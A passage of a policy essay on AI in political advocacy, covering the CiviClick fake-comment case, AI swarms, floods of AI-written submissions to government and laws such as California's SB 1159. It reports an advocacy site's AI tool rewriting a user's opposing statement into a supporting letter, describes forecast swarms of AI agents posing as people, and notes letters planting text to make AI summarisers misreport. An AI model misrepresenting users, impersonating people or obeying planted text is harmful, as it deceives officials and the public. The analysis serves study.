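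The district's staff wrote to 172 people whose names were on the emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages. Staff also found several messages that came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Another email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written.

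Many accounts of the case make two accusations together, that AI wrote the emails and that people hadn't agreed to send them. The evidence for the first is weak. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Takemura that the company did not use AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it sells AI tools for personalising messages. A Sierra Club campaigner who supported the rules was highly sceptical of the denial. Before the controversy, in a sponsored interview in Campaigns and Elections, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, Clevinger had credited the victory partly to using personalised messages instead of form letters. Software can personalise a letter without a language model, so his comment doesn't settle whether the campaign used AI.

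The three denials are better evidence that some people hadn't agreed, though some of the three may have clicked a button months earlier and forgotten. But five replies are far too few to show how common the problem was. If they were a random sample, the share of emails sent without permission could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 emails. The sample probably wasn't random, since someone who never wrote to the district might be unusually keen to reply, or might delete the inquiry as spam. To estimate the share to within five percentage points, the district would need about 400 replies, so at the same response rate it would have to write to nearly 14,000 people.

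The total number of emails doesn't prove fraud. Clevinger said in the interview that CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people, so a response rate of only 4 per cent would produce 20,000 emails.

The claim became stronger as people repeated it. The district had found three people who denied signing the messages, but by June 2026 a coalition of California's cities and counties was telling legislators that many people had denied it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026).

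### Did the emails change the vote?

The rules would have passed if two of the seven members who voted against them had switched sides. Insiders at the district told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Evan George, who watched the meeting and later wrote Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026), recalls that many members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes. Carlos Rodriguez, who voted no, said some of his constituents were ready to run him out of town.

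But Rodriguez may have been thinking of real constituents. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many of them opposed the rules because of the cost. Klink said that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed them. The board also had legal reasons to hesitate. A federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

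Klink and Clevinger said that CiviClick's work made the difference, but they were promoting their services at the time. The emails probably added to the pressure on the board, but nobody has shown that they changed two votes. A researcher could learn more by comparing what each member said about the rules before the emails arrived with that member's vote.

Even if the emails changed no votes, they may have harmed people's agency. The three residents had an advocate they had never instructed, and board members who wanted to know what their constituents thought had to work from a record they couldn't trust.

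In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Their letter also covered a campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had never sent the emails in their names. The prosecutors don't appear to have announced an investigation, lawsuit or charge, though California has passed SB 1159, a law on AI in public participation.

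### Real people with the wrong opinions

A campaign can also misrepresent people who did take part. In September 2026, The Contrarian's *Before astroturfing for Paramount* described a website where a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities was gathering support for a merger between Paramount and Warner Bros. When the article's writer entered a statement against the merger, the site's AI tool replaced it with a letter in favour. The writer is a critic of the merger and knew what kind of site it was, but the group's spokesperson accepted that the replacement should not have happened and said the group had strengthened its safeguards. The site later closed the survey.

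The same article reports a subtler problem in Knoxville, Tennessee, where the group had campaigned to keep surveillance cameras. A resident said that letters went to the county commission in the names of people whose survey answers supported the cameras, but apparently not in the names of people who opposed them.

Suppose 1,000 tenants answer a similar survey from the utility, and 300 of them oppose the stove bill. The utility's site sends the senator 300 letters against the bill and none in favour. An investigator who rang all 300 writers would find that they exist and mean what they wrote, yet the senator would think tenants were united against the bill. Rivalry can help here, because the charity could collect letters from the other 700. It helps less against invented tenants, because the charity can't easily prove that somebody doesn't exist.

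### A forecast of AI swarms

So far, these campaigns have mostly sent each official a large batch of messages. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect longer-lasting campaigns in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that pose as many different people, coordinate with one another and adapt to people's reactions. Older bots were easy to detect because they repeated a script. A swarm's invented people could each have their own personality, take part in an online community for months and gradually shift what its members consider normal.

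The main danger is a false consensus. Suppose a tenant has no opinion on the stove bill and thinks any one neighbour has a 60 per cent chance of being right about it. If ten neighbours reach the same view independently, the odds that they are right are 1.5 to the power of ten, or about 58 to 1. If a single operator is behind all ten, their agreement counts as no more than one opinion, so the odds are at most 1.5 to 1. A tenant who can't tell the difference will be far too confident, even if every step of their reasoning is correct.

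Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass politicians and journalists until some of them leave public life. Ordinary people might retreat into private groups once they suspect most strangers online are fake. Because AI companies train models on text from the internet, a swarm's invented conversations could also influence the assistants that people use to check claims.

An earlier operation gives some reason to doubt the forecast. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large campaign on Twitter before the 2016 American election, but 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that human labour, crude messages and slow learning limited the operation, and that AI can improve all three. That is plausible, but a swarm's better-written posts still won't persuade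 most users if they never see them.

Evidence since the forecast is mixed. The texting campaigns before the 2026 midterms showed that AI systems can now hold thousands of political conversations at once, and the CiviClick case suggests that some customers will buy large-scale displays of public support. But in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot arguing covertly barely changed people's opinions. That experiment used one chatbot per person, so it didn't test the effect of an apparent crowd.

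Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for cases where officials or outside experts blamed AI for a surge in requests to governments. Only a few of the 84 cases they found involved organised hostile campaigns, such as mass challenges to voters' registrations. They saw no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. This suggests that swarms aren't yet common in dealings with government, but it is weak evidence about social media.

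The lack of a proven swarm is also weaker evidence that none exist than it seems, because a good swarm would be hard to notice. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that large political swarms are already operating. If investigators would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting any that existed, finding none should lower that estimate to about 9 per cent. If the chance of detection is only 30 per cent, the estimate should fall only to about 41 per cent.

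Competition might not deter swarms even when investigators detect them. According to Schroeder and colleagues, some operators may welcome exposure, because news that a debate was full of fakes can create as much confusion as the fakes did. Such an operator would have no reason to fear exposure by a rival. If the rival responded with a swarm of its own, citizens would find it even harder to tell what their neighbours believed.

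### When real people send too much

Schmitz and colleagues mostly found a different problem, which they call agentic flooding. AI increases the number or complexity of requests to government so sharply that it strains the government's capacity. The people behind the requests are usually real and acting in good faith.

To find cases, the researchers searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government, including courts, benefits and public consultations. An AI system with web search suggested 2,288 services that might be affected. A case had to meet three conditions to enter the final dataset.

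- AI had to have a plausible way of making requests to the service cheaper.
- There had to be evidence that demand for the service had changed.
- A government source or a reputable outside source had to have attributed the change to AI.

After a human reviewer checked the results, 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions remained. Government sources blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources blamed it in the other 26. About a quarter of the cases involved channels such as public consultations and freedom of information requests, and the rest involved courts and other public services.

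These data can't show that AI caused the surges. Demand for a service also depends on the economy and changes in the law, among other things, and an official who notices a lot of fluent letters may blame AI for a rise that began for another reason. Some of the increases started before ChatGPT came out. Only 25 cases included figures for demand over time, and the dataset leaves out services where demand stayed flat, so the surges have no comparison group. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge these limits and don't estimate how common flooding is. They think they probably missed many cases, because officials can recognise AI more easily in a long letter than in a short online form.

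A better test would compare services that accept long free-form letters with similar services that accept only short forms. If demand rose much more after 2022 for the services that accept letters, AI would be a more likely explanation than the economy.

In 87 per cent of cases, the surge came from AI systems that made text easy to produce, and people usually handled the rest of the process themselves. A person therefore still tends to send the message, which is reassuring about premise 6, but the sender may not control what it says. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages, and few senders can have read that much before approving it.

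Requests became longer or more complex in 90 per cent of cases and more numerous in 60 per cent. Both happened in half of the cases. The strain has been moderate so far. Governments responded in just over half of the cases, often with small steps such as guidance on using AI.

Some of the extra demand supports premise 1. When Boston introduced an app for reporting problems to the city, reports rose by 33 per cent without AI, presumably because people had been putting up with problems that were too much trouble to report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes Objector, a British service that looks for grounds to oppose a planning application and writes the objection. Its founders built it after spending hundreds of hours fighting one application. Neighbours without that much time can now object too, although the council then has more objections to read.

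Officials are also overloading one another. Requests to the office that drafts bills for the US House rose by 72 per cent in the first 60 days of the current Congress, according to *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026). The office's lawyers report spending longer cleaning up AI-written drafts from members' staff than writing a bill from scratch.

### What an overloaded office misses

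Scully and Henderson also describe a case in Sydney, where a go-kart track was in danger of losing its site. The track's operators appealed on social media, and their supporters, with help from AI, sent the city council 3,682 submissions, almost all in favour of the track. Until May 2026, the council's record for submissions on a development application was 800. The operators pointed out that the submissions came to 345,000 words and would take council staff 45 days to read.

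The estimate of 45 working days looks high for reading alone. The submissions averaged about 94 words, so someone reading 250 words a minute could read them all in 23 hours. Forty-five days would allow nearly six minutes for each submission, which is closer to the time needed to log, sort and summarise it. Even so, the council had to do far more work and learned little from it beyond the fact that go-kart fans support go-karting.

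An office that only wants to know how many letters support each side can handle a flood of letters by reading a random sample. Suppose a senator gets 4,000 letters about the stove bill, and two aides each spend ten hours a week on mail, at three minutes a letter. Together they can read 400 letters a week. If they choose those 400 at random, their estimate of support among the letter writers will usually be within about five percentage points of the true figure.

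The aides are much more likely to miss an argument that few people make. If one tenant writes that older flats need new wiring before they can take an electric stove, the aides have a one-in-ten chance of reading that letter. If ten tenants write to say so, the chance that the aides read at least one of the letters is about 65 per cent. Overload therefore harms the senator's ability to learn from letters more than the ability to count them.

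AI can read every letter, but this helps officials only if they ask it for the right things. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses an AI tool to classify each comment on a proposed rule as supportive, opposed or neutral, according to Lee (2026) in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. For the stove bill, the senator would learn little more from this than from a random sample of letters. A tool that listed every distinct argument, however rare, would be more useful. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, thinks such analysis could help officials take in more of what the public tells them, but warns that biased systems could weaken the voices of particular communities.

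Letters that take little effort to write also make it harder to tell how strongly people feel. Suppose that a letter takes half an hour to write, which people value at $10. A hundred tenants with asthma care enough about the stove bill to write, but 5,000 homeowners who are mildly against it don't. The senator gets 100 letters, all in favour. If AI cuts the effort to ten cents' worth of time, the homeowners write too, and the senator gets 5,000 letters against the bill and 100 for it.

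Every letter is honest in both cases, but the first inbox is a better guide to who cares most, and the second to how many people are on each side. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote SB 1159, asks how an official can tell what matters to the public once writing takes no effort. Officials could ask people how a bill would affect them, but anyone can exaggerate in reply.

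### How distrust harms genuine writers

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent state legislators about 32,000 emails on several policy issues, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3. The legislators replied to GPT-3's emails almost as often as to the students' emails.

The similar reply rates don't show that the emails changed anyone's position, since an office can reply politely to a letter and otherwise ignore it. The legislators also had little reason to suspect AI in 2020. Staff who have read about CiviClick might now suspect every well-written letter, but nobody seems to have tested this by repeating the experiment with current models.

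Agencies' stated plans suggest that many are becoming warier. The South Coast district is considering a system that would require proof that a human sent each comment. Other agencies are considering ways to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Political Wire.

Screening letters for AI-written text is a poor way to find invented supporters. Suppose an office gets 1,000 letters. Real people wrote 600 without help and 300 with a chatbot, and a campaign sent the other 100 as ordinary form letters in the names of people who had never agreed to them. A detector flags 90 per cent of AI-written letters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would flag 305 letters, and 300 of them would be genuine. If the campaign had used AI to write its false letters, the detector would catch 90 of them, but more than three-quarters of the letters it flagged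 would still be genuine.

People who need the most help with writing would be the most likely to lose their say. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that AI tools can be especially valuable to people with disabilities. The First Amendment Coalition, which opposed California's bill, told the committee it feared an agency could declare someone to be an AI system and leave their comment out of the record.

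An office might instead keep all the letters and take them less seriously. If officials think half of all letters are fake, they may count each one as half a letter. Five hundred genuine tenants then have the influence of 250. This distrust can help the campaigns that caused it, because they can invent twice as many supporters to make up for the discount, while the tenants can't double their numbers.

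It could even give the utility a reason to fake support for the charity. If officials discovered that a thousand tenants supporting the stove bill were invented, they might stop believing the real ones, and the charity would struggle to prove it wasn't responsible.

Requiring proof of identity would deal with invented people more directly than an AI detector, but it would also discourage some real people from commenting. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Planning Magazine that each new safeguard is likely to put people off taking part, even as fake comments make the remaining comments less credible. California's open-meetings law for local government currently lets people comment without giving their real names, which matters to a tenant whose landlord opposes the stove bill and might read the public record.

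## Rules for AI advocacy

A rule on AI advocacy is worth having if it restores one of the six premises, shuts out few real people and is hard to evade. California has concentrated on premise 6, that advocates speak for real people and officials can take in what they say. On 30 September 2026 its governor signed SB 1159, which state senator Christopher Cabaldon had promoted by citing the CiviClick emails about gas heaters.

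### SB 1159

California's SB 1159 excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from the meaning of "person" and "member of the public" in seven state laws, including those on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review. An agency therefore doesn't owe the usual reply within ten days to an AI agent that requests records on its own. No legislator voted against the bill at any stage, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and it should take effect in January 2027. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wasn't sure how much difference the definition would make, since no agency treated AI systems as people.

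The committee added two provisions that matter more. One protects people who use AI in their own dealings with an agency, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". A tenant can therefore have a chatbot write a comment to an air-quality board. The law gives charities no such express protection, but it doesn't forbid them to write with AI.

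The other provision bans knowingly using AI to make it look as if a real person contacted an agency when they didn't. It states no penalty, and because it covers only AI, a campaign could evade it with ordinary mail-merge software. CiviClick's chief executive denies that the company used AI in the gas-heater campaign. If that is true, the ban would not have covered those emails, even the ones sent in the names of people who had never agreed to them.

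SB 1159 also lets agencies check for AI with the detection tools that another California law requires large AI companies to provide. Those tools cover images, audio and video. They might expose a synthetic witness on a video call, but they won't help identify letters written by AI.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, early drafts also covered the Political Reform Act, California's law on lobbying and campaign money. The drafts excluded "other nonhuman entities" as well as AI. Nakano (2026) pointed out in *Legislative Update*, an April memo to the commission that enforces the act, that "person" in the act includes companies and committees, which aren't human. Read literally, the bill could have interfered with companies' duties under the lobbying rules. By June the bill no longer covered the act, probably for this reason, and the final text doesn't either. SB 1159 therefore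 doesn't settle how lobbying law applies to an AI advocate. It also has little to do with letters to a senator about the stove bill, because the seven laws mostly concern agencies and public records.

### "You're not human"

Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, opposed the bill. According to the Senate privacy committee's analysis, it didn't want Californians to worry that the government would start answering unwelcome speech with "you're not human, you're an AI". It argued that officials had no clear way to tell who was human and would have to invade people's privacy to find out. The First Amendment Coalition feared that the bill would deter reporters and researchers who use AI to send the same records request to many agencies. Both groups pointed out that agencies can already ask people to narrow a burdensome request.

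At a June hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Cabaldon replied that any human direction was enough, even if it took one second and the person barely thought about it. Someone could type three words into an advocacy group's form, let software write the rest and press send. The agency would have to show that no human was involved, and Cabaldon warned local governments to be "airtight sure". He had also refused some supporters' request for a perjury penalty, because he didn't want people to have to prove they were human.

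Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said at the same hearing that the amendments had largely met the group's privacy concerns. She still wanted records requests taken out of the bill, arguing that they give someone a right to the document, while a public comment gives only a right to be heard.

Cabaldon's answer should reassure the tenant, but it also makes the law easy to evade, since a campaign needs only one click from a real person for each letter. His answer also doesn't quite fit the final text. A reporter who tells an agent to send 400 records requests has directed all of them, but 400 may not count as ordinary participation, and a court would give more weight to the text than to what Cabaldon told a committee. Standing agents are even harder to classify. Cabaldon said that even very remote human direction was enough, but he also described the problem as agents only loosely connected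 to a goal a human had set, and the tenant's standing agent fits both descriptions.

### A ban with a penalty

A less famous California law does more to stop invented supporters. The state already banned lobbyists and lobbying firms from faking public support, and from writing to state officials in the name of an invented person or of a real person who hadn't agreed. AB 1736, signed in July, extends this ban to anyone who employs lobbyists, such as the utility (GovBuddy, *AB 1736*, 2026). Breaking it is a misdemeanour, whether or not the campaign used AI. A real supporter, such as a tenant, can still agree to sign a letter that somebody else wrote.

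The ban doesn't cover a group that employs no lobbyists. If the utility secretly paid such a group to send false letters, the utility would still be breaking the law, but a prosecutor would have to prove the connection. The ban also protects only certain officials. Justia's *Section 82004* (2025) defines an "agency official" as someone at a state agency. Under the Fair Political Practices Commission's *State Agency*, a body counts as a state agency only if it covers more than one county and meets three other conditions. A regional air district might qualify, but a city council would not.

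The same statute forbids lobbyists and lobbying firms to deceive officials about important facts, which supports premise 4. AB 1736 did not extend that ban to their employers. If the utility replaced its lobbyist with an AI advocate that it ran itself, and the advocate told a senator a false story about power cuts, it would be unclear whether anyone had broken the rule. Extending the ban to employers would fix this and would place little burden on honest employers.

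### Who counts as a lobbyist?

Federal law has a similar gap. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A lobbying contact is a spoken or written message to certain officials on a client's behalf, for example about a bill or regulation. An organisation has to register if it employs at least one lobbyist and spends more than a threshold amount on lobbying, currently $16,000 a quarter.

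An AI advocate isn't an individual, so it can't be a lobbyist under this definition. Its emails probably still count as lobbying contacts, because a lobbying contact is defined by its subject and its recipient. If the utility has a registered human lobbyist, it should include the cost of the AI advocate in its reported spending, although the public wouldn't learn how many messages the software sent. If nobody at the utility qualifies as a lobbyist, the utility seems to have no duty to register, however many messages its AI advocate sends. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

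AI could also take over enough of a registered lobbyist's work that the person no longer has to be registered. Suppose a utility's employee works 520 hours a quarter and spends 120 of them, or 23 per cent, lobbying Congress, which is enough to count as a lobbyist. If an AI system takes over the drafting and research and the employee's lobbying time falls to 30 hours, or 6 per cent, the employee no longer meets the definition, even if the utility now contacts four times as many offices.

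Congress could base registration on money spent and contacts made, whether by people or software, and set the thresholds high enough to exempt a tenant who uses a chatbot. Reports could name the principal, the bills and the company that supplied the model. The reports would help with premise 5, because the charity could see whether its opponent's advocate ran on the same model as its own. They would also help with premise 2, because rivals can't agree to hold back unless each can see how much the other is sending. The utility could evade the rule by moving its money into outside lobbying, which the act mostly ignores. States have their own definitions of a lobbyist, so they would need to make the same change to cover a bill like the one on stoves.

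### Telling people what they are talking to

Since 2019, California has banned some deceptive uses of bots, which it defines as online accounts whose activity is all, or substantially all, automated. The ban applies when a bot's operator intends to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so influence a purchase or a vote in an election.

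The law leaves out most AI advocacy. A bot that poses as a neighbour but says nothing false about the candidates may be legal. The law doesn't apply to a campaign about the stove bill, because a vote in the legislature isn't an election. An operator could also have staff write a good share of the messages so that the account no longer counts as a bot. AB 410, a stronger bill that would require bots to identify themselves at the start of a conversation and answer truthfully when asked, was still in a Senate committee in April 2026.

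Even a perfect labelling law might not change much, because in the British experiments what weakened a chatbot's effect was disclosing its intent to persuade. A better rule would require an AI advocate to say whom it represents and what it wants the listener to do. The tenant could then allow for the utility's interest, much as the senator does in the models of biased experts. The charity would have to disclose the same things and would also lose some influence, even if all its figures were right.

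The European Union's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires political advertisements to name their sponsor and give details such as what the sponsor paid. It covers messages designed to influence legislation as well as elections, so a paid European campaign to influence a law on stoves would have to comply. Campaigns need people's explicit consent to use their personal data to target them online. They may not use profiling based on sensitive data such as health or political opinions, so a charity couldn't pick out people with asthma. Someone who gives a personal opinion is exempt.

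Google and Meta have already stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU, blaming the new regulation. Small groups that campaign there have lost a cheap way to reach voters. It is less clear how rules written for advertisements apply to a chatbot that writes a new message each time.

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. This doesn't include software that only helps to organise a campaign and whose output voters never see. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027. That delay doesn't cover a separate duty to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system.

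A campaign that uses a general chatbot for a high-risk purpose can take on the chatbot supplier's duties, so it can't avoid the high-risk rules that way. The paperwork would be much harder for a charity with three employees than for a utility. An AI advocate that lobbies only legislators isn't classed as high-risk.

### What free-speech law allows in the United States

American lawmakers could not copy all of these rules, because courts in the United States accept disclosure requirements more readily than bans or limits on political speech. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure by paid lobbyists in 1954 and by the sponsors of election advertisements in 2010. But in 1995 it struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets, in a case about a woman who had campaigned against a school tax. A law that required every AI-assisted letter to carry a name would burden a tenant who wrote one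 in much the same way. A law that covered only organisations with large lobbying budgets would have a better chance of surviving in court.

The court also held in 1976 that the government may not restrict some people's speech to make other people's relatively louder. That rules out the most direct fix for premise 2, which is to cap the utility's messages so the charity can catch up. Premise 4 is hard to enforce too, because the court decided in 2012 that lies don't lose constitutional protection just by being false. The government can still punish fraud and perjury. A ban on signing letters with other people's names resembles a ban on fraud, so it is more likely to survive a court challenge than a general ban on false political claims.

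California passed three laws on AI in elections in 2024, according to the Assembly committee. One required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and another banned people from distributing certain deceptively altered material. Courts blocked both. The third required campaigns to disclose their use of AI.

Officials have much more freedom to decide how to treat the letters they receive than to limit them, because the right to petition doesn't require officials to listen. Even if a legislature can't stop a utility from sending a million copies of a letter, it can count them as one argument.

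### Fees and caps, or more capacity

A government overloaded with submissions can discourage them or get better at handling them. In the cases of flooding collected by Schmitz and colleagues, governments had made access harder in 17 per cent, introduced AI tools in 25 per cent and made small changes to the service in 15 per cent. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Japanese authorities blocked comments from certain internet addresses during an energy consultation.

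Fees and caps are quick to introduce, and they worked in earlier surges. A fee can also make a contest between organisations fairer. In the unequal contest between the utility and the charity, a $1 fee would raise the cost of a message from 50 cents to $1.50 for the utility and from $2 to $3 for the charity. The utility would then win 67 per cent of the time instead of 80 per cent, and the total number of messages would fall from 400,000 to about 222,000.

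The fee therefore helps with premises 2 and 6, but it damages premise 1. The tenant would have to pay a dollar to send one more letter, from which they could expect to gain almost nothing. Schmitz and colleagues warn that such barriers deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most and may not deter hostile campaigns. Charging only from a sender's tenth message onward would spare the tenant, but the office would have to identify the sender. In the United States, a fee for writing to a legislator would also invite a lawsuit over the right to petition.

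A cap on the number of submissions does not limit their length, so a rule of one letter per person would still allow a 4,000-page letter.

An agency can add capacity to handle submissions without shutting anyone out. It could replace an open text box with a form that asks which clause a person objects to and how it would affect them, and software could then group the answers. But a serious redesign can take years and may need new legislation. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to fall back on fees because nothing else will be ready when a surge arrives, so they recommend identifying the most exposed services now. A campaign could also plant text in its letters that makes an AI system misreport them, so the agency would need to compare some of the summaries with the original letters.

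### Proving that a person sent it

Schmitz and colleagues also recommend digital identity checks, which would let an agency enforce a per-person limit automatically. More than 100 jurisdictions already have such a system, though the quality varies greatly. The risk to privacy depends on what the checks reveal and to whom. If the tenant has to upload a driving licence with each comment, the agency holds a list of everyone who commented in support of the stove bill, and a landlord might get hold of it.

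A better design separates the residency check from the comment. A trusted office, such as the one that issues driving licences, would confirm once that the tenant is a real resident and put a digital credential on the tenant's phone. When the tenant comments, the phone would use cryptography to prove to the agency that the credential is valid and hasn't already been used on this proposal, without revealing whose it is. Someone with no documents or no phone would need another route, such as a public library.

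Even this wouldn't show that the tenant had read the comment. The utility could pay 1,000 residents $5 each to use their credentials, and the $5,000 total would be cheap compared with most lobbying campaigns.

It may be better to put the burden on whoever sends letters in bulk. A firm that submitted more than, say, 100 letters on other people's behalf could have to keep a record of each person's consent, and the agency could inspect a random sample. This would not affect a tenant who writes alone. If one letter in ten lacked consent, a check of 30 records would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. Unlike the supposed senders whom the South Coast district wrote to, the firm couldn't ignore the request, although it could forge the records or split the letters among smaller firms.

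### Counting breadth instead of volume

Jess Scully and Jack Henderson of RadicalxChange, a non-profit that promotes new forms of democratic participation, want congressional offices to stop rewarding the volume of letters altogether. They propose summaries that identify positions supported by people who otherwise disagree. Ten thousand letters that make the same point would count as one view held by one group.

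Suppose 5,000 people write about a bill about stoves, and software sorts them into three groups by their opinions on other questions. Some of these people would accept more than one outcome.

| Outcome | 4,000 gas customers | 800 tenants | 200 parents of children with asthma | Total who would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the bill | 90% | 20% | 5% | 3,770 |
| Pass it with a grant for rewiring | 60% | 70% | 65% | 3,090 |

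A simple count favours rejecting the bill. One way to measure breadth of support is to rank each outcome by its lowest support in any group. By this measure, the grant wins by 60 per cent to 5 per cent. Another 10,000 letters from gas customers with the same mix of opinions would not change these percentages.

Scully and Henderson argue that a cheat would have to invent many different kinds of people who agree on only one thing. But under the ranking rule in the example, one kind of invented person could be enough. The utility could invent 600 parents who share the real parents' opinions on other questions but would accept only rejection of the bill. Support for the grant among parents would fall from 65 per cent to about 16. Support for rejecting the bill would be lowest among tenants, at 20 per cent, so rejection would rank first. Small groups would be the easiest to fake, so an office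 that used such a system would have an even greater need for identity checks, or for a rule that is less sensitive to a single group.

Breadth also doesn't measure merit. A statement such as "tenants deserve clean air and fair rents" might please every group without helping the senator choose, while a serious objection that concerns only tenants in old flats would rank low. The senator would therefore also need a separate list of unusual arguments.

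Scully and Henderson propose a trial in five to ten volunteer House offices from both parties. They submitted the idea in response to a call for suggestions, described on the Committee on House Administration's *Modernization & Innovation* page, that closed at the end of August 2026. They say the tools have already worked in places such as Taiwan and Bowling Green, Kentucky. But people there mostly voted on one another's statements, whereas a congressional office would have to infer opinions from letters. The trial could test this by asking some of the letter writers whether the software had put them in the right group, and by adding fake letters to see whether the software detected them.

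### Publicly funded advocates

None of these rules would give an advocate to people who have none, so they don't help make premise 1 true. Public money could pay for those advocates. Most American states already fund an office that represents consumers when regulators set utility prices. In California, groups that make a substantial contribution to a decision by the utilities commission can claim back their costs, which utilities then recover from their customers. This system rewards useful arguments rather than volume, but groups have to fund the work themselves first.

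Tax funding also solves the free-rider problem among the million households that each faced a $10 loss. A publicly funded advocate with a budget of $50,000 would cost each household five cents, and none could leave the others to pay. AI makes this more practical because $50,000 now buys far more research and drafting than it used to.

Premise 5 is the one most at risk. A legislature can punish an advocate that annoys it, and since 1996 Congress has largely barred the lawyers it funds through the Legal Services Corporation from lobbying. A public advocate also has to choose a side when the people it represents disagree. An office charged with keeping energy bills low might oppose the stove bill, which would not help a tenant who cares more about asthma.

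Vouchers would let the tenant choose an advocate instead, and money the tenant controls is harder for a legislature to withhold from one unpopular group. The utility might respond by setting up a friendly-sounding residents' association to collect the vouchers. Any group that accepts vouchers should therefore have to publish its other funding sources and let members see and change its instructions.

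### Shorter and slower messages

When researchers held AI to roughly human speed and length, it lost its lead over coached debaters. This suggests that rules could limit the amount an AI advocate says rather than the content. Legislatures already limit the length of in-person testimony. At the hearing on SB 1159, the committee allowed each side two witnesses with two minutes each.

A page limit on written testimony would extend this to AI advocates. The charity would have fewer claims to check, which helps with premise 4, and an aide could read everything before the vote. Some evidence needs more space, so the committee could accept long appendices if every claim the advocate wanted the senator to consider appeared in the short version. The utility might split a thousand pages among a hundred friendly groups. To prevent that, groups with the same main funder would have to share one limit,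 which is another reason to require disclosure of who pays.

Limits on private messages to voters would be much harder to enforce. If a law capped each message at 54 words, the debaters' average, the software could send six in a row, so the cap would have to cover the whole conversation. Only the campaign and its suppliers would know whether the campaign had complied, and a campaign that ran a downloaded model on its own computers could switch the limit off. American courts would also be sceptical of such limits. In 1949 the Supreme Court let cities restrict loud sound trucks, whose noise people in the street can't easily avoid, but a voter can stop answering a text.

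A voluntary standard for the companies that sell these services has a better chance. Their bots could send short messages by default and give longer answers only on request, so a tenant could still ask for all 37 claims about the stove bill.
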